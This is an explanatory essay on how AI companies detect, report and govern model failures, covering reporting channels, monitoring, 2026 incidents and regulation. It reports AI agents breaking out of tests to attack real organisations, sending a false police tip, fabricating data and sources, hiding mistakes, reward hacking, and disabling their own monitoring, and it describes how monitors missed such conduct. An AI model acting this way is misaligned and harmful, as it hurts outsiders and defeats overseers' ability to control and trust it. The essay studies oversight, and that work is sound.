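Legal protection and anonymity reduce fear, but someone still has to volunteer. A company could instead ask every person who worked on a product, separately and before each release, what they know. This should help when several people are each waiting for someone else to speak, because an engineer who is asked personally can't assume that a colleague will answer for them. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

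The wording matters even more for indifferent employees, who can truthfully answer "no" to "Do you have any concerns?" Questions such as "Did any test give a result you couldn't explain?" or "Did anyone leave a result out of the report?" are about facts, so someone who noticed a strange result but didn't care about it can still answer, and would have to lie to withhold it. In the earlier example, ten people who each reported a flaw with probability 0.05 produced at least one report 40% of the time. If a direct question raised each person's probability to 0.3, and they still acted independently, the figure would be 97%. These numbers are illustrative. Direct questions don't help if a person never looked at the result, and a frightened person may still lie, especially if the manager reads the answers. After the twentieth release, many people will also tick "no" without reading the questions.

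A duty to report gives reluctant employees an excuse, because "I had to report it" sounds less disloyal than "I decided to". IZA World of Labor, which summarises economic research, lists both moral reluctance and fear of retaliation as reasons employees keep quiet, and a duty may ease the moral reluctance in particular. It can also prompt indifferent employees to report if the company punishes silence. But enforcing the duty requires proof that someone knew about a problem, so employees may avoid learning about problems, or hide one they failed to report on time.

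The hospital studies found that hospitals did not report most of the harm events that states required them to report, mainly because their own systems had not identified them. People can't report harm they don't recognise, even when they have a duty to. A duty to report would be more likely to work if it came with a short list of specific triggers, such as a skipped test, a changed threshold or a model acting outside its permissions.

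The best-known example of a neutral recipient for safety reports comes from aviation. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The FAA then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

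A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts may call to ask for details, then return the strip and remove anything else that could identify the person. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards and put the anonymised reports in a public database. The FAA will generally not fine someone or suspend their licence for an accidental violation they report within ten days, provided no crime or accident was involved and they have a clean recent record.

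NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received around 100,000 reports a year in recent years. Its effect on accidents is harder to establish, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. NASA also warns that the number of voluntary reports doesn't measure how often a problem occurs.

A neutral recipient can make people less afraid to report problems, while protection from penalties can motivate even people who don't care about safety. A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude, for example, has a selfish reason to report it. An AI company could copy this by promising that employees who quickly report their own mistakes, such as running a test on the wrong version of a model, won't be penalized for them in performance reviews. But this gives no incentive to employees who have done nothing wrong, including most engineers who notice a bad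 answer from a chatbot.

In 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees asked for something similar in an open letter, which AIWI quotes as calling for a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use outside firms to run their hotlines, but these firms pass the reports back to the company, which decides what to do. NASA's analysts can compare reports from many airlines and warn all of them about the same hazard. No outside firm does this for AI companies, so an engineer at one company may be the first to report a flaw that engineers at other companies have already seen.

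## Monitoring after release and during internal use

Even a well-protected reporting channel depends on somebody sending a report. Monitoring uses the records an AI product creates as it runs, so it can find flaws that engineers missed, ignored or were afraid to report. It can also cover a period that many release reviews miss, when a company's staff and testers are already using an unfinished model.

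### From a log to a stopped system

Monitoring starts with logs of what users asked and what the model answered. For an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, the logs also show which commands it ran and which websites it contacted. Automated monitors search these records for signs of trouble and alert a person. Staff then hold an incident review to work out what happened and what would have prevented it. A company can also set rules that automatically suspend a system before anyone reads the alert.

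In the summer of 2026, Anthropic introduced an automatic response to suspicious actions by models in its tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The first response therefore doesn't depend on staff noticing the action or choosing to do something about it.

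Searching old records is slower, but it can turn up problems that nobody had thought to define. OpenAI has AI models read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and look for places where the user's mood got worse. The models then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and group their findings by theme. OpenAI found that these conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain breaches of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. But users may leave a conversation happy after a model flatters them into a bad decision, so this search could have missed much of the harm from the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

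People still decide what the monitors should detect, so a narrow definition of harm limits monitoring, as it did in the hospitals. People also have to read the alerts, which is hard when real problems are rare.

At a hypothetical company, AI agents carry out a million tasks a day and do something seriously wrong in ten of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones raises about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time. If a second monitor rechecks the alerts, keeping 90% of the real ones and removing 99% of the false ones, the reviewer gets about 18 alerts, eight of them real, but the company misses about two of the ten bad tasks instead of one.

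Anthropic's reviewers made this kind of mistake with training environments, the practice tasks on which the company trains its models. Some environments let a model earn a high score by cheating, which can teach it to behave badly elsewhere. Automated monitors flagged some of these environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissals. Without that check, a reviewer who dismisses every flag would clear the queue fastest and look the most productive.

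Workload was part of the problem, because by spring 2026 Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each flagged one. In April, the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In both cases, managers accepted a delay because of a monitoring finding, although losing a few days or weeks of training time is a smaller sacrifice than cancelling a product.

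### Why internal use can escape review

A review at public release comes too late to prevent problems that arise before then, while staff use the model to write code or do research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. It says that governance of internal deployment for the most advanced systems "appears absent".

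The main concern is that AI companies will use their most capable models internally first, possibly with more access and fewer safeguards than the versions they sell to customers. Competition could make this worse, because a company whose model speeds up AI research may never release it, to keep it from rivals. A release review would then never take place.

Stix and colleagues found that regulations on dangerous organisms, new chemicals and new pesticides include risk assessments and limits on access during research, before any product is sold. They also read more than 20 laws and proposals on AI in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could be interpreted to include internal use, so some existing rules may already cover it.

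Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend, before staff start using them. They also recommend rules on who may use an internal model and for what, a new board to oversee decisions about internal deployment, and a new team to supervise it. Companies would share information about the models with selected staff and government agencies, and prepare emergency plans with governments. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that little is publicly known about internal use. They focus on two extreme dangers, losing control of a scheming AI and a hidden accumulation of power, whereas many of the incidents that came to light in 2026 involved models that went to excessive lengths to finish an assigned task.

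Companies had filled part of the gap by then. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a review of some agents that only staff will use. By August 2026, Anthropic ran its most autonomous internal agents in isolated environments or behind classifiers, and automatically reviewed changes to its infrastructure code. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. That spring, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

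In that effort, Anthropic still overlooked tests, especially those run with outside partners. It watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally used automated review after the tests had ended, and only on a sample of transcripts (the full records of what a model did). The people involved evidently cared about security but had not considered that a model could do real damage during a test with a fictional target.

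Tests are difficult to govern because a release review needs their results, so the review comes too late to decide whether running them is safe. Testers also switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the model may be more dangerous during a test than after release.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had identified three incidents, the earliest from April.

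All three happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In four runs it identified the company as real and continued the attack. It obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour, before the repository's own security system removed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

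A check triggered by reports would not have caught these incidents, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It published its findings on 30 July, six days after detection. The earliest incident had gone undetected for at least twelve weeks.

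The hurried search had also left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for an outside investigation that METR was preparing. They showed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe.

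Those four incidents involved seven test runs. Anthropic doesn't say how large its samples were, but a random 5% sample of runs would have had only about a 30% chance of including any of the seven.

Reviewing millions of transcripts requires AI, but the reviewer can make the same mistake as the model it reviews, which is another example of common-mode error. Anthropic tested several newer monitors on the transcripts from its first three incidents. Its live monitors, which block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

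Anthropic's own reviewers had drawn a similar conclusion at first. In July, the company said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude had treated the internet as part of the exercise. By September, it believed that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It now regrets making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. A company that blames the model as well as a misconfiguration has to change how it trains the model, in addition to closing the connection.

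Outsiders can rarely check an interpretation like this. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing incident reports rely largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and browsing history. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it much more access for at least eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from before and after the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. When METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage, it had to rely mainly on the company's answers.

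The incidents led to several changes besides the new classifier. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until its partners had better protections. It now asks partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and to make sure the task can be solved. It also asks them to instruct the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. Anthropic added pre-release tests for this behaviour because its earlier tests had not shown how severe the problem was.

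These tests suggest that the problem is smaller in newer models but not solved. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice at the time, so checking for misconfigurations would not have prevented the incident. It has since changed this practice.

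### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases from tests and internal use, some involving websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, and getting around restrictions on data and web access. The company said the known cases had "minimal real-world impact". It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

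In the best-documented case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the website contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but had not told the model to avoid submitting forms.

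The police website marked the false tip from Anthropic's Claude as spam and never forwarded it, so the only check that worked in time was the police's own. The police learned of the incident when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

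Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This is a strong response because staff who want access back must first show that the monitoring works. However, tests without internet access are less realistic, so they may miss problems that appear only on real websites.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

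In 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for software developers and used it as a message board. They wrote roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the incident.

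*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known about the takeover for weeks. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting behaviour that doesn't look like a traditional security incident. That is a fair point, but the lack of a standard also meant that once staff had classified the takeover as another example of a known problem, nobody had to tell the public about it.

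On 16 September the company published a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, summarises them:

- During training, an unreleased version of Astra left notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. This happened 27 times.
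- GPT-5.6 Sol, also in training, left itself notes about concealing mistakes.
- A model used exposed credentials without permission to look for earnings figures, failed to find them and invented the data.
- A model that had solved a question by itself fabricated a web source because the instructions required one.
- Agents used an internal software repository to exchange messages.
- Agents that were supposed to use only local files uploaded files to public websites to share them.

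Staff could find the notes because OpenAI records the reasoning its models write down while they work. No employee had to suspect a model first, but somebody had to decide the notes were worth investigating. The framework is voluntary, so the company can still choose not to publish a case.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

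The delay in notification seems most serious in the Australian case. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor. Even so, the people responsible for protecting the data did not know for about three months that there was a breach to investigate.

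The table shows how long each step took. All dates are in 2026 unless stated otherwise, and "unknown" means the cited accounts give no date.

| Incident | Happened | Detected | Affected parties told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January | August, while collecting transcripts for METR | Unknown, by 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic: break-ins by three other models | April onwards | 24 July, by a search of transcripts | 27 July, except one organisation reached later | 30 July |
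| OpenAI: takeover of a German wiki | Unknown | Unknown, weeks before disclosure | Unknown | 4 September, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI: breach of the Medicare portal | June | Unknown | September | Unknown |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | July | Unknown | Unknown | 21 July |
| UK AI Security Institute: test of Mythos 5 | July | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August |
| Anthropic: false tip to the police | 18 July | Unknown | 7 October | 9 October |
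| Anthropic: other actions on real websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 9 October |
| OpenAI: first six published reports | Mostly the six months before publication, one from October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | 16 September |

The detection column would be the most useful for judging a company's monitoring, but it has the most gaps. Without the detection date, outsiders can't tell whether the police waited 81 days because Anthropic had not noticed the tip or because it had noticed and said nothing. Where the dates are known, Anthropic's delay was almost entirely in detection. In the wiki case, OpenAI had already detected the problem, and the delay was in disclosure. Better monitors would help with delays in detection but not with delays in disclosure.

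Each disclosed incident is evidence that prevention failed, but also that someone eventually detected the failure. Anthropic's four break-ins therefore don't show that it is less safe than a developer that has disclosed none and may never have looked for any.

However, the companies deserve only partial credit for detecting these incidents. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and found the January break-in because it was preparing for METR. OpenAI disclosed the wiki takeover after outsiders had exposed it. Anthropic's routine monitoring had run for months without finding any of the four break-ins, so without outside prompting, all four might still have been unknown after a year.

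### David Robinson and the dispute over gradual release

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, argued in an essay in *The Atlantic* that the company's trial-and-error approach guarantees periodic failures of this kind, because it learns what is unsafe by seeing what goes wrong.

Under the nuclear standards that Robinson prefers, an operator has to show before start-up that the plant could withstand a range of accidents. The plant has several independent barriers, and the reactor shuts down automatically when certain limits are crossed. The operator also investigates small faults as possible warnings of large ones. Anthropic's tests were far from this standard. The company acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

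The comparison with nuclear power is weaker for proving safety in advance. Engineers can calculate what happens when a reactor loses its coolant, but they have no comparable theory for predicting what a new AI model will do on an unfamiliar website. The nuclear industry also learned partly from failure. American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

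OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). The training pause in August and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 support the claim that it slows down. But slowing down after a model has shown worrying behaviour is still a form of trial and error, so the reply doesn't fully answer Robinson's objection.

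No company can discover every problem in advance, and a small, closely watched release is the safest way to discover the rest. OpenAI did this with an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited, monitored internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had not captured, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. If OpenAI had only run more of the same tests instead of letting staff use the model, it might not have found the problem until many more people were using it.

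Withholding models also has a risk. If a company releases nothing for two years and then launches something far more capable, its users, security teams and regulators have to deal with every new problem at once. Releasing models in smaller steps gives them time to adapt, and each step provides evidence about the next.

This argument works best for frequent problems. If 1,000 monitored tasks produce no serious failure, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, assuming that the monitors would have caught any failure and that later tasks are similar. At a million tasks a day, a rate just below 0.3% would still mean almost 3,000 serious failures. A small release can therefore reveal that a model often gives wrong doses, but it probably won't reveal a one-in-a-million disaster. Robinson's case for requiring protection in advance is much stronger for irreversible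 harms.

A gradual release that limits only the number of users can still expose outsiders to harm. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had not agreed to try a new product, and both incidents began in tests, so a slower public release would have prevented neither. For an agent, a company would also have to expand access to the internet and outside systems in steps, and wait at each step long enough for its monitoring to find problems. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic would have needed to wait more than three months.

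## Whether internal structures need outside enforcement

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decided for themselves how closely to watch their models and when to tell outsiders what had gone wrong. There is a serious case for leaving these decisions to companies. Their engineers know the products best and can change a control within days, while a legislature may need years. A law written in 2025 would probably not have mentioned AI agents that take over a little-used wiki. Punishment can also make companies secretive. A company that expects a fine for every incident has a reason not to look for incidents, whereas pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because NASA can't punish them.

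The argument for outside enforcement is that a company can weaken its own controls as quickly as it can strengthen them, and is most tempted to do so when a control is about to delay a product. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If the report is accurate, the warnings reached people who had the authority to act on them but didn't. Competition adds to the pressure to weaken controls. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it might fall behind rivals that had made no such promise, and a rule that bound every developer would weaken that argument.

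Some companies accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for deciding such questions through democratic processes and points out that the federal government has resources no company can copy, such as classified intelligence. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the proposal would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Outside enforcement can also be combined with internal governance, because a government can require a company to have a check and still let the company's engineers design it.

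### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should set up:

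- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes the problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers

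The accord's structure is close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added. The controls have to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), they must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as several companies' models had just done. On paper, the accord goes further than most companies' own frameworks, which barely mentioned internal audit when Stelling and her colleagues scored them.

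The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the resulting deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment about the board is less firm, as companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

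These steps come in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor is supposed to test. Unless the company already has a suitable board committee, as OpenAI does, its executives will probably choose the auditor. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date without a completed audit.

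A company that misses the dates faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Basu, praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws.

The government may still have some influence. In October, the task force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". It set up a working group on the accord, and one of its leaders is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its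 first official meeting. Public criticism from the White House can hurt a company, though officials would first need to learn that the company had broken its word.

The American chemical industry tried a similar approach after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, in which members promised to improve safety and reduce pollution, at first without outside audits or real sanctions. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that members improved more slowly. Companies with worse records may have been keener to join, so the programme may not have slowed their improvement. But the result is still a reason not to treat membership as evidence of lower risk.

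### Binding rules in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a detailed way to meet those duties. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show compliance by other means. Meta declined to sign the Code, but the Act still applies to it.

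The Code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is unusually specific about internal governance. A company has to assign four responsibilities: overseeing how it manages severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that the work is adequate. It can satisfy this requirement by adopting a standard arrangement:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees the process.
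- Executives who run research or products manage the risks those activities create.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and has no responsibility for research or products.
- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, reports to the board on whether the process works.

Anthropic made its chief science officer its Responsible Scaling Officer, which would probably not meet the Code's rule about a separate executive. The Code also requires management to give the people responsible for risk suitable staff, money, information and computing power, which OpenAI's former team for controlling very capable AI reportedly lacked.

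Companies that follow the Code must also have qualified outsiders test a new model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra only 16 weekdays before the model launched.

Besides protecting whistleblowers, California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model, uses outside assessors, manages risks from internal use and makes sure that staff follow these processes. A company that materially changes its framework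 must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document, doesn't report a critical safety incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. This makes precise promises risky, because "we will test every three months" is much easier to break than "we may test where appropriate." Companies were already replacing "would" with "may" when SaferAI scored their frameworks, and SB 53 gives them another reason to do so. The EU Code reduces this problem by specifying much of what a framework must contain.

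| | White House accord | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding Act, optional Code | Binding |
| Internal structure | Controls, internal team, external auditor and board committee | Separate oversight, management, monitoring and assurance | Whatever governance the company describes in its framework |
| Main recipient of results | The company's own board committee | The EU's AI Office | The public and state officials |
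| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The size of a fine matters most when breaking a rule is profitable. If a company gains *G* by skipping a check, and the chance that a regulator discovers and proves it is *p*, a fine *F* removes the expected profit only if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

As an illustration, suppose that skipping a test earns a company $50 million by bringing a launch forward, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million, which is just enough. A single fine under SB 53, at most $1 million, would be far too small even if the company were certain to get caught. However, a court case could also embarrass the company, reveal internal documents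 and help other people sue, so a violation could hurt the company more than the fine alone.

### What a regulator can verify

A regulator can easily check whether a structure exists. It can read the minutes of a board committee, and ask who the risk officer reports to and whether that person also runs a product team. With access to dated records, it can also check the order of events, such as whether reviewers received the test results before they approved a release.

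Companies that follow the EU Code have to supply much of this evidence to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. They must give the office unredacted access to their framework within five business days of adopting it. By the time a model goes on sale, they should also have sent the office a report on the model's risks and how they decided to proceed, though they may sometimes send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later. The office may also ask for records of key risk decisions. These records could still omit an unfavourable test, so the regulator, like an internal auditor, also needs insiders to report omissions.

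Verifying that people do their jobs well is much harder. Minutes might record that the risk officer "challenged the assessment" when the officer only asked one question. An empty reporting channel could mean that there are no problems or that staff are afraid to report them. The Code's suggested signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use. These measures are sensible, but managers who know that a regulator will read the survey have a reason to encourage positive answers.

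Testing the product directly avoids some of these difficulties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies. If a company reports that its model refuses certain dangerous requests and the regulator finds that it doesn't, something in the company's process has failed, even if the minutes show no problem. The regulator could then investigate whether the testers missed the problem or an executive ignored it.

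Such work needs specialists. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. They expected the chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, which would give the evaluation unit roughly two to seven staff per company. A company may well have many times that number of safety staff.

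The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It still depends on companies to tell it about many problems. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (quoted in a Chinese news report, 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when it knows that its model was involved. Anthropic took months to discover its earliest break-ins, so the five days would not have begun until the summer.

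SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has caused harm. Many of the break-ins and unauthorised website actions of 2026 would probably not have qualified, so the companies could have chosen not to report them without breaking this part of the law.

### Do outside inspections reduce harm?

Randomised inspections of ordinary workplaces show that outside enforcement can reduce harm. California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't.

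Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more. Allowing for chance, the fall in the injury rate could have been between about 2% and 18%. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses, reduced sales or put employers out of business.

Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that chose their own controls. The inspections also didn't depend on a worker complaining, so they could help even at workplaces where everyone was indifferent or afraid. It is unclear whether employers responded to the fines, the advice or the inspector's attention, so it is also unclear which of these an AI regulator should copy.

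More inspections don't always help, however. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where the environmental regulator doubled the rate of inspections at randomly chosen factories. Compliance rose only slightly. Because the extra visits were random, they found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's usual visits, which targeted factories it already suspected. The paper estimates that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

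A mix of targeted and random checks seems best for an AI regulator. The regulator could use incident reports and tips to decide which companies to examine closely, and also check randomly chosen releases and test logs at every company. The random checks would show how common problems are and make it riskier for companies to be careless about products that nobody suspects.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

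The accord relies on external auditors rather than government inspectors, and another experiment in Gujarat tested how much such auditors can be trusted. The state required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the client.

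Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group continued to hire auditors as usual. For the other, the researchers changed several rules at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
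- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many auditors had reported values just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors.

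Factories with the reformed audits also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical difference between a factory's readings and the average). The heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction. This part of the result is the most relevant to product risk.

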